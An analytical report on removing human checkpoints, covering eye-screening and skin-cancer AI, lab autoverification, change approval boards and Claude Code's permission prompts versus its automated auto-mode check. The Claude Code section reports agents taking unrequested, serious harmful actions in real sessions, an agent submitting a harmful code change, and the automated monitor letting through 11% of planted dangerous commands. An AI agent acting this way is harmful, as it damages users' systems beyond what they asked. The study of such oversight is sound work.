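The human grades are an imperfect standard. A second grader sees only a tenth of the images that the first grader calls clear. If a system spotted disease that the first grader had missed, the study would usually have counted that detection as a false alarm.

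Rudnicka and colleagues report no systematic differences between ethnic groups, which fairly describes the results for severe disease and for the eight systems taken together. But a screening programme would use only one system, and DRISTi caught 91.0% of referable disease in White patients, 86.4% in south Asian patients and 83.9% in Black patients. With DRISTi, a Black patient with referable disease would be about 1.8 times as likely as a White patient to go home without a person having looked at the images. DRISTi also flagged fewer Black patients who had no referable disease (38%, compared with 54% of White patients), which suggests that their images must show stronger signs before it flags them. EyeArt, by contrast, caught 97.8% of referable disease in White patients and 98.5% in Black patients.

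Age can matter even more. MONA caught 90% of referable disease in patients under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over, whose photographs are often less clear.

The Scottish audit also looked for ethnic differences and found none, but it was too small to rule them out. It included 117 Afro-Caribbean patients, of whom only 16 needed more than a routine appointment. The software flagged all 16, but that could easily happen even if it missed one in ten such patients. The London study doesn't settle the question, because the supplier of GradingM, the software used in Scotland, did not take part.

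England has been more cautious than Scotland. As of May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading, but it was consulting on a review of the technology (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to the review, some systems are as good as the first human grader and could be tested in real NHS services, but some may perform differently by ethnicity or age.

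### Laboratory results released by rule

For decades, clinical laboratories have released many routine results without human review, a practice called autoverification. The rules are usually simple. A potassium result, for example, might go straight to the doctor if it lies within set limits, the analyser reports no fault, the sample is in good condition and the value is close to the patient's last one. If it fails any of these checks, a staff member reviews it.

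The limits alone would not be enough. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and if they burst during collection or transport, a dangerously low potassium level can look normal. Analysers can detect burst cells, so a rule that holds damaged samples prevents this error, which a person who saw only the number would miss.

Other errors would get past both the rules and the person. If a nurse mixes up the tubes of two healthy patients, both sets of results may look normal. Reading every result before release would catch almost no more of these mix-ups, and a better labelling system would help more.

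The share of results that a laboratory releases by rule is weak evidence of safety, because the laboratory can raise it by widening the limits. Staff also run control samples with known values through the analysers. This is a good way to detect a faulty instrument, but it doesn't show how many wrong results the release rules let through. To estimate that, staff would have to investigate a random sample of released results, repeating the tests where possible.

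### Conditions that made removal possible

In all of these workflows, the software answers one question about one kind of input, and releasing an item has one fixed consequence. An AI that summarises police files is harder to assess this way, because a summary can be wrong in many ways nobody listed in advance.

The software also releases only the results it rates as low-risk, but the acceptable error rate among them differs between programmes. In eye screening, a few misses per 1,000 released results are acceptable because most are not urgent and the patient will soon be screened again. The Scottish audit was based on a 12-month interval between appointments, but since 2022 patients in Scotland with two clear results in a row have been allowed to wait two years. A miss can now go unnoticed for longer even if the software is as accurate as before, so a change elsewhere in a workflow can weaken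 the original case for removing the human check.

Somebody can usually find out later whether a release was right, although the answer may be uncertain. The seven eye doctors in the Scottish audit gave identical grades in only 20 of the 127 disputed cases. Removing the human check can also make it harder to find out whether a result was right. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested a possible successor to the current software on records from 2006 to 2016. The new software caught 98.5% of referable disease and would have left only 44% of screening episodes for people to grade. But the current software was already in use for part of that period, so some of the "no disease" grades in the records probably came from it. If both systems missed disease in the same patient, the comparison would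 count the new software's result as correct.

Continuing checks can supply independent answers if they cover enough items. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020) describes continuous internal checks and a twice-yearly test in which every grader, including the software, assesses up to 100 images. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026) requires health boards to take part in the national quality scheme and maintain their grading software to national specifications. A test of 100 images would reveal a breakdown but is too small to reveal a gradual decline. Even if half the images showed disease, a fall in the catch rate from 98% to 95% would add only one or two misses.

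Macdonald and colleagues describe a stronger check for England, in which a person would grade 10% of the images that the software calls clear. The programme already does this with images that its first human graders call clear. With EyeArt in north-east London, the audit sample would cover about 5,000 visits a year and include about 20 misses, enough to notice if the number doubled.

The same 10% check would be much less useful in breast screening. In Córdoba it would have covered about 2,000 of the unread examinations, and on average one of those would have contained a cancer that radiologists could find. A programme that stopped reading low-risk mammograms would also have to track interval cancers, and might wait two years or more to learn that something had gone wrong.

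## What happened when software teams dropped approvals?

Some software teams let an AI agent run commands without asking a programmer each time. Others let programmers release changes without permission from a manager or committee outside the team. The evidence comes from surveys and a company's tests of its own product, so it is weaker than the evidence from the screening trials, but it includes a large test of an approval step using a deliberately planted error.

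### Approving an agent's commands

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't show how many dangerous commands users let through. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

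The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Because even the testers' early rate was far below auto mode's, breaks or shorter sessions would not have brought them close to it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the planted prompt's position. If it didn't, the decline may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, such as those who clicked fastest.

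Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers therefore stopped six of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16, in line with their overall rate of 13.6%. With only six catches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even 11% is below their overall rate. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder than average for people to catch too.

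Adding human approval back on top of auto mode would have reduced the escaped errors from 116 to 110. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous in real use, a person who also checked every command by hand would stop one extra dangerous command in about 175,000 prompts. At five seconds a prompt, that is about 240 hours of work. The extra check is worthwhile only if the average dangerous command that escapes auto mode does more damage than 240 hours of a programmer's time is worth.

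### Weaknesses of the tester study

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be chance, but the testers were working in a test environment, so unlike real users, they couldn't lose their own work to a destructive command.

Real users also know what they asked for. In an earlier round of tests, Anthropic found that auto mode's automated check had detected the danger in most of the risky actions it let through, but had wrongly classified them as authorised by the user. A user who reads the prompt can correct that mistake more easily than a tester working on somebody else's task. The added catch rate of attentive users could therefore be well above 5%, though the study doesn't show how far above.

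Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, all 116 of auto mode's misses could come from one or two commands that it tends to allow, and the 89% would be much less certain than you'd expect from a sample of 1,053.

The tester study also doesn't report false stops. In the earlier tests, the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary sessions. A false stop here does much less harm than recalling a healthy woman for more tests, because Claude learns why the check blocked the action and usually finds another way to do the job. The software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic offers this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but a count of blocks doesn't show how many of them were right.

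The earlier tests also included 52 risky actions from real sessions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The check missed 17% of these, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It argues that auto mode performs better than the approvals people actually give, which is the right comparison for most users but not for careful ones.

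### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two workflows in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model rated each session on how much harm an action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the harm scale, 0 meant something easy to undo, such as overwriting a scratch file. A score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a customer database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

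Harm that was rated 7 or higher for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions, so the uncertainty in these percentages can't be calculated.

The biggest problem is that users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, Vorwerck (2026) quotes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action himself. If many users do the same, sessions with manual approval will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. Those sessions could then involve more harm even if manual approval were safer, just as intensive care wards have more deaths than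 other wards.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each type, and the safety systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automated ones. The published percentages would then mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if a blocked action is itself a reason to flag a session, and many of those extra sessions would be harmless. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because its sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

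Using a model as the grader raises another doubt, because if it judges authorisation much as auto mode does, it will tend to miss the actions that auto mode wrongly allowed. People could test for this by grading a random sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

Under "manual approval", some commands also ran without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing this, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, so some of its advantage may come from suspending them, which Anthropic could also have done while keeping the prompts. But users who wrote such rules to avoid the prompts might then have switched to the setting with no checks at all.

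Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. But nobody assigned these people to auto mode at random, and programmers who already produced a lot of code had the most reason to switch because they had the most prompts to avoid. Even if auto mode caused the increase, more submitted code would not necessarily mean more useful work.

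Anthropic sells Claude Code and chose which results to publish. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode protects users from malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The approval study needs independent confirmation just as much. A good replication would randomly assign programmers to one mode or the other while they worked on their own projects.

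### Fewer and larger decisions

The tester study compared the existing human checkpoint with an automated one, but did not test an improved human checkpoint. One possible improvement is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions, since users reject a far larger share of Claude's plans (39%) than of its single permission requests. But a plan may not mention a dangerous command. Planting a dangerous step in some plans, as the vendor did with single commands, would show whether people also catch more errors when they review plans.

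People could also review only the doubtful actions. The automated check in Anthropic's earlier tests had two stages. The model first made a quick yes-or-no decision, erring on the side of blocking, and then checked the actions it had flagged more carefully.

| | Correct actions blocked | Risky actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

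The second look removed nearly all the false stops, but it also released about a tenth of the risky actions. If a person reviewed only the actions that the filter flagged and the second look cleared, they would see about 8% of the correct actions instead of all of them. The overall miss rate would fall from 17% to about 12% if they caught half of the risky actions in that group, or to about 16% if they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did. Anthropic did not test this arrangement, and the group would include only about five of the 52 risky actions, so these figures are only a reason to try it.

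Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This limits the damage from uncaught errors without making errors less frequent, and it works even when nobody is reviewing the agent's actions. The restrictions need maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and they make agents less useful, because many jobs require network access.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. But a user who has just clicked through 50 routine prompts may be no more likely to catch a dangerous one than the testers were, so this advice works best if auto mode handles the routine commands and the user sees only the important ones. Some customers already work roughly this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all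 his coding but reads every code review Claude writes for him before his colleagues see it.

### Approval by an outside board

Long before AI agents, many companies required a senior manager or a committee, called a change advisory board, to approve software changes before release. DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google Cloud, has studied this practice by surveying people who work in technology.

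Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which drew on more than 9,200 survey responses, found that approval from outside the team was associated with much slower delivery and had a "negligible" effect on the number of failed changes. Teams whose members reviewed one another's changes did better. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) found that outside approval was associated with less frequent releases, longer waits and slower recovery from failures, but was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

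*Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes, summarises the book's comparison of four approval arrangements. Teams performed worse if an outside body approved every change, and better if they relied on review by colleagues or had no approval process. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. This arrangement is the closest of the four to Anthropic's advice on live infrastructure, and the result gives no sign that it slows teams down much.

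DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people. Those whose organisations required formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Teams in this group typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and about half of their changes caused a failure that needed fixing. In every other group, the typical failure rate was at most 15%.

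DORA suggests that slow approval can cause failures as well as delay. If every release must wait for a monthly meeting, a team will save up its changes and release them together. A release with 40 changes is harder to test than one with two, and when it fails, the team has 40 possible causes to check. The survey data fitted this explanation. The board members may also miss mistakes because they see only a description of the change and may never have worked on the program.

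### Limits of the surveys

The finding on speed is convincing, partly because it is almost true by definition. The 2014 report measured performance by how often teams released changes, how long each change took to reach users and how quickly teams recovered from failures. A step that makes changes wait will usually worsen the first two.

The finding on safety is much weaker. In the 2014 data, the failure rate did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing, which most programmers would expect to prevent failures. A measure that can't detect the benefit of testing may not detect the benefit of a board either. People also estimated their own organisation's failure rate, which counted a brief fault the same as a disaster, so a board that prevented one ruinous release in ten years would barely have changed it.

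The causation may also be reversed, since DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Suppose that 30% of changes fail at companies with fragile systems and 20% at companies with sturdy ones. The fragile companies then set up approval boards, which cut their failure rate to 20%. A survey would then find the same failure rate with and without a board, even though the boards were preventing a third of failures at the companies that had them.

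The surveys can't rule this out, because each one recorded practices and results at a single point in time. The 2019 analysis partly adjusted for industry, company size and respondents' experience, but not for how fragile each company's systems had been before it introduced approvals. DORA found its respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so they came mostly from organisations that already knew its ideas. The report's 3% margin of error assumes a random sample, but this sample wasn't random.

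The 2019 report also contradicts itself about the earlier evidence. It says that heavy approval processes correlated negatively with failure rates, which would mean fewer failures. But its next paragraph reports no evidence of fewer failures and calls this consistent with the same earlier research. The second version matches the 2014 report, so the first is probably a mistake.

A company with an approval board can get better evidence from its own records. If the board has rejected 12 of 3,000 changes in two years, engineers can judge how many of the 12 would have caused harm and whether a colleague or an automated test would have stopped them anyway. That would give a rough estimate of how often the board catches harmful changes that other checks would miss, although it would leave out mistakes that programmers avoided because they knew the board would review their work.

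DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends replacing the outside board with a colleague who reviews each change while the team is still working on it, with automated tests to catch faults early and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A person who knows the program still checks each change. Many banks and government agencies have to follow rules that require someone other than the author to approve a change, and this review can satisfy those rules.

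### When AI writes more of the code

DORA collected the evidence on outside approval before AI agents wrote much code. At that time, a peer reviewer could usually assume that the author of a change understood it. If an agent wrote the change, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely, so the results for peer review may not apply.

The programme's more recent work looks at what happens when teams produce more changes. Harvey's *DORA 2025* summarises that year's main finding: AI makes delivery faster, but often less stable where a team's foundations are weak. Google Cloud's list of important foundations includes strong automated testing, mature version control (a full record of changes that lets a team go back to an earlier version) and fast feedback. These results also come from surveys, but they are a reason not to drop approvals just because they have become slow. A team with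 poor tests may be relying on its reviewers more than it realises.

Human reviewers can still stop serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how a maintainer of a public software project refused a harmful change from an AI agent in 2026. One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch harmful changes, but this maintainer was doing the kind of review that DORA recommends, by someone who knows the project, rather than clicking through a stream of prompts.

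Dropping approval for each command also leaves more work for whoever reviews the finished code. Google Cloud reports that testing and change approvals often become bottlenecks when AI speeds up programming. If a team's reviewer is busy 76% of the time and auto mode does increase submissions by 25%, the reviewer will be busy 95% of the time. In the simple queueing model, the average wait before a ten-minute review rises from about half an hour to more than three hours. The team could hire another reviewer or improve its tests so that each review takes less time. Otherwise, the reviewer may start to approve code as quickly as Claude Code's users approve commands.

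## What evidence shows that errors will not rise?

To show that errors won't rise, a team has to compare the errors that escape now with those that would escape without the checkpoint. It needs to measure what its reviewers catch, test the workflow without them, and decide in advance how large an increase in errors it could accept.

England's National Health Service (NHS) faces this task with DERM, Skin Analytics software that assesses photographs of skin lesions. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, hospitals use it for patients whom family doctors have urgently referred for suspected skin cancer. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the images. A dermatologist reviews any lesion that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that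 discharges patients alone*, reports that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England are adopting it in a three-year rollout from autumn 2026.

### Measuring what reviewers catch now

Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, but only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Some of the weapon images that airports plant in X-rays of bags are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of these images and judged that 24% had visible flaws and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. A screener who notices a flaw gets credit for a catch without having recognised a weapon, so the measured catch rate may be too high. Real errors that got past review and were found later make better test items than invented ones.

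Judging one person takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling results and using a large, representative set of threats. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that even in aviation, research has not confirmed that these measurements are reliable and valid.

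Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the system's own. Suppose half of all items are easy and half are hard. The system gets every easy item right and 2% of the hard ones wrong, so 1% of all items are wrong. Reviewers miss 10% of errors in easy items and 50% in hard ones. If the team plants errors evenly across both, it will measure a miss rate of 30% and expect reviewers to miss errors in 0.3% of all items. But all the real errors are in hard items, where reviewers miss half of them, so they actually miss errors in 0.5% of all items.

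Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a theoretical paper on AI in software security, expresses the gap as a covariance:

escape rate = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the system gets an item wrong, t is the chance that the reviewer would miss the error, and E is the average over all items. In the example, the product of the averages is 0.3% and the covariance adds 0.2%. Ghanem suggests dividing the miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on planted ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the planted errors were a fair test, but in the example it is about 1.7.

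To find the miss rate on real errors, the team needs blind re-review, in which qualified people judge a sample of items again without knowing what the system or the reviewer decided. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 items, of which 100 are wrong. They stop 260 items, including 60 of the wrong ones, and approve the other 9,740. If the team re-reviews everything they stopped and a random 1,000 of the items they approved, it will find about four escaped errors in the sample. That suggests about 39 among all approved items, but the number could plausibly be from 11 to 100, which puts the reviewers' catch rate between 38% and 85%. Planted errors can give a more precise figure, provided re-review shows they are about as hard to catch as real ones.

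### Override rates and agreement rates

Many teams already record how often reviewers override the system. A low override rate, like a high approval rate, can result from either a good system or an inattentive reviewer. This example, which leaves out false stops, shows how.

| | Good system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Items wrong before review | 0.5% | 5% |
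| Errors the reviewer catches | 90% | 9% |
| Override rate | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Escaped errors per 10,000 items | 5 | 455 |

Removing the reviewer from either workflow would add 45 escaped errors per 10,000 items. But the poor system needs a better checkpoint, and the override rate doesn't reveal this.

Ghanem recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. If 5% of items are wrong and reviewers override 0.45% of items, they catch at most 9% of the errors. The comparison can therefore reveal poor review, but even a high override rate wouldn't confirm that review is good, because some or all of the overrides may be false stops.

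A high override rate is just as ambiguous. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months of DERM's use at a hospital in North West England, where dermatologists checked every discharge it proposed. Of 311 patients who had both an AI diagnosis and a human review, the reviewers overrode DERM's decision for 80, about a quarter, and sent them for an appointment in person. Only four of the 80 turned out to have cancers that DERM had called benign.

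Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, suggests that Skin Analytics track disagreement between DERM and clinicians to look for automation bias. If disagreement falls, clinicians may be deferring to DERM more often, or staff may be taking better photographs. Planting errors could help distinguish the two, because clinicians who defer more would catch fewer of them.

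One system can agree with human reviewers more often than another and still be less accurate. Suppose reviewers answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly for 5% of items. A system that copies all their answers, including the mistakes, agrees with them 100% of the time, while a system that is always right agrees with them only 95% of the time.

The comparison also has to measure the judgement that the workflow depends on. Earnshaw and colleagues checked diagnoses against laboratory results for 318 biopsied lesions. Dermatologists gave the exact diagnosis 62% of the time and DERM 29%. But triage depends on recognising that a lesion may be cancer, and DERM caught 95.3% of cancers, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists' leading diagnosis. Even this comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, because they had been suspicious enough of every lesion to order a biopsy.

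### Testing the workflow without the checkpoint

There are four common ways to estimate what would happen without the reviewer.

| Design | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective replay | The system decides old cases with known outcomes | Recent changes in the cases, and errors that the old records also missed |
| Silent running | The system decides live cases, but nobody sees or acts on its answers | Changes in people's behaviour once the answers count, and errors that people and the system both miss |
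| Paired trial | Both workflows decide every live case, and staff act if either raises a concern | Harm that would have appeared later if staff had followed only one |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which workflow handles each case | Harms too rare for the size of the trial |

Replaying old cases takes little effort, and a team can repeat it whenever the system changes. But old records often contain a definite answer only for cases that somebody doubted, which can distort the results, a problem called verification bias. Suppose doctors biopsied 90 of 100 cancers and mistook the other ten for harmless lesions. A system that makes the same ten mistakes will score 100% on the biopsied cancers, although it catches only 90% of all the cancers.

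In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues had a dermatologist review every lesion that DERM assessed. All of them work for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM. This second review catches some of DERM's misses, but if the dermatologist also judged a cancer benign and ordered no biopsy, DERM's answer would be recorded as correct.

Outcomes were also missing for 26,183 of the 116,419 lesions. DERM missed about 220 cancers among the lesions with known outcomes, according to a rough calculation from the published catch rates. If only 1% of the lesions without an outcome were missed cancers, the number of misses would more than double. A performance case should include this calculation whenever outcomes are missing.

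Silent running uses current cases, and neither side's verdicts influence the other's, so it is a good way to estimate the added catch rate. A paired trial, like AITIC in Spain, lets staff act on both sets of verdicts. A randomised trial, like MASAI in Sweden, can also compare later harm and changes in people's behaviour.

All of these designs require someone to search equally hard for errors in both workflows. Otherwise, removing the reviewers can seem to reduce errors because fewer are found. Suppose ten of every 1,000 items are wrong, reviewers stop and record six, and complaints reveal a quarter of those that escape. With the reviewers, the team records seven errors, six from reviews and one from a complaint. Without them, it records two or three, all from complaints. Recorded errors fall even though escaped errors rise from four to ten.

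### When a test finds no errors

A team that checks 300 items and finds no errors hasn't shown that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is r and the items are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean items the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. Lijo's rule of thumb for auditors is based on this calculation.

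Finding one error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n. A team should plan for some errors, because even a good enough system will often fail a test that allows none. If the true rate is 0.05%, a sample of 3,000 has a 22% chance of containing no errors. To bring the bound below 0.1%, the team would need about 4,700 items if it allowed one error and 6,300 if it allowed two. It should set the sample size and the number of errors allowed before it starts, since adding items until the result looks good makes the test too easy to pass.

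The formula assumes that checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The formula also assumes that future items will resemble those in the test, so the team needs new evidence after a large change in the system or its inputs.

An early study of DERM shows how much these assumptions matter. At two NHS trusts, an updated version marked 1,783 patients as eligible for discharge, and nobody found a cancer in any of them. That gives a bound of 0.17%, or about one patient in 600. Skin Analytics' researchers concluded that they had enough evidence to stop having a dermatologist check low-risk lesions.

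Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) disagreed in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. After the update, the share of cases with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% at one trust and from 15.5% to 9.7% at the other. New software can't change how many patients have cancer, so they suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result. If the study had recorded only half the cancers among the discharged patients, the bound would be 0.34%. DERM had also assessed only 75% of the 14,500 cases, and the published data didn't show whether the rest were harder to judge.

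Earnshaw and colleagues later found four missed cancers among 311 patients, or 1.3%. If the true rate had been the same in both studies, the chance that all four would occur in the much smaller one would have been about one in 2,000. The patients, the software's settings or the follow-up probably differed. Earnshaw and colleagues note that each trust can have the software adjusted to the level of risk it prefers. Finding no missed cancers at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the software will miss none at another.

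Proving that very rare harms won't increase can take an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12 and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Counting less serious errors gives an answer sooner, but the team then needs evidence that serious errors rise and fall with them.

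### Showing that the new workflow is no worse

Many workflows already have some escaped errors, so the useful question is whether removal would add too many. For a non-inferiority trial with two arms, the number of items in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (m − D)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the escape rates with and without the checkpoint, m is the margin and D is the true rise in the escape rate. The 1.96 comes from a one-sided 2.5% test, under which a workflow that is worse by the whole margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. The 1.28 comes from 90% power, which means that the trial has a 90% chance of succeeding if the assumed rates are right.

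| Escape rate with checkpoint | Escape rate without it | Margin (percentage points) | Items per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 | 8,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.5 | 13,600 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.25 | 33,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 84,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items the trial needs. Someone also has to check whether each item was right, which may cost more than the trial itself.

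If removing the reviewer is the only change, the team may need far fewer items than a two-arm trial would. The escape rate then rises by the share of items in which the reviewer stops an error that would otherwise have taken effect. To measure that share, the team can leave the checkpoint in place, have experts judge everything the reviewer stops, and count the genuine catches. If reviewers catch one error per 1,000 items, about 2,100 items give a 90% chance of showing that the rise is below 0.5 percentage points. A two-arm trial would need about 27,000 items for the same result.

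This shortcut is valid only if nobody would behave differently without the reviewer, and if reviewers work as usual during the count. It also doesn't show how many errors a repaired checkpoint would catch.

### Choosing a margin

The margin should depend on the harm an extra error does and the benefit of removing the checkpoint. In the earlier cost example, a checkpoint costs £4.50 per item and an escaped error costs £2,000. Removal breaks even if the escape rate rises by 4.50/2,000, or 0.225 percentage points. With a margin of 0.5 points, removal could add up to £10 per item in error losses to save £4.50.

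With a current escape rate of 1%, testing a margin of 0.225 percentage points takes about 41,000 items per arm. If an escaped error costs £50,000, the break-even rise is 0.009 percentage points, and testing that margin would take about 26 million items per arm. A team that can't run such a trial shouldn't choose a larger margin just because it is easier to test.

The margin must also be smaller than the checkpoint's effect. If a reviewer lowers the escape rate from 1% to 0.4%, a margin of 0.6 points would allow the reviewer's entire benefit to be lost. It helps to state the margin in relative terms too, because 0.5 points sounds small but is a 50% increase on an escape rate of 1%.

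Careless measurement makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. If checkers find only half the escaped errors in each arm, a true rise of 0.8 points will look like 0.4 and seem to fall within a margin of 0.5. The team should therefore plant errors for the checkers as well, to measure how many they find.

### Severity and subgroups

A workflow can make fewer errors overall but more of the serious ones, so each level of severity needs its own result and its own margin. Among skin cancers, for example, melanoma can spread and kill, while basal cell carcinoma, the most common type, rarely spreads.

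The figures from McLauchlan and colleagues show the difference that categories make.

| Lesion | Share that DERM caught |
|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 98.1% |
| All melanoma, including the earliest stage | 96.9% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 98.1% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 97.9% |
| Pre-cancerous lesions | 94.6% |

DERM missed about one melanoma in 32, and about one invasive melanoma in 53. NICE had warned in an earlier draft of its guidance that the system could miss one melanoma in 20.

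Stanciuc reports that Skin Analytics also says DERM is correct 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer, so about one in 200 of the lesions it calls benign would be cancer. This figure depends heavily on how common cancer is among the patients. Only about 6% of urgent referrals are skin cancer, so discharging patients at random would be right about 94% of the time. The share of each type of cancer that DERM catches is more informative.

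Results for subgroups matter because a system can perform well on average and badly for a minority, as one of the eye-screening systems in London did for Black patients. The number of errors or cancers in a subgroup matters more than its size. To show that a system catches at least 95% of cancers in a group, a study needs at least 59 cancers from that group, even if the system misses none of them. The 1,230 lesions in Earnshaw and colleagues' study included four from patients recorded as African and 16 from Asian patients. Most suspicious lesions are harmless, so these small samples give almost no information about missed cancers in either group.

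### England's evidence plan for DERM

NICE's committee at first recommended more research on DERM, but in May 2025 NICE allowed hospitals to use it for three years while Skin Analytics collects further evidence. NICE's *Recommendations* require regular monitoring of DERM's performance, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if the company doesn't collect the evidence.

The direct comparisons with dermatologists were small. In one study, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists looking at photographs caught 97%. The study had only 67 cancers, so the difference was two cancers, and the confidence interval for DERM ran from 85% to 98%. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, neither this study nor the main comparison with in-person examinations tested for equivalence. The committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but overlapping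 intervals don't show that two methods are equally good, especially in a study this small.

The committee also considered an estimate that human review would raise the share of cancers caught from 95% to about 98%. Among 10,000 patients, 6% of whom had cancer, reviewers would find 18 cancers that DERM alone would miss.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists two essential evidence gaps that Skin Analytics must fill before NICE can recommend DERM for routine use. The first is DERM's effect on resources and the care pathway, including referrals, appointments, biopsies, costs and waiting times for diagnosis. The second is its accuracy in people with black or brown skin (types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale). NICE wants data both from hospitals that let DERM discharge patients without human review and from hospitals that keep the review.

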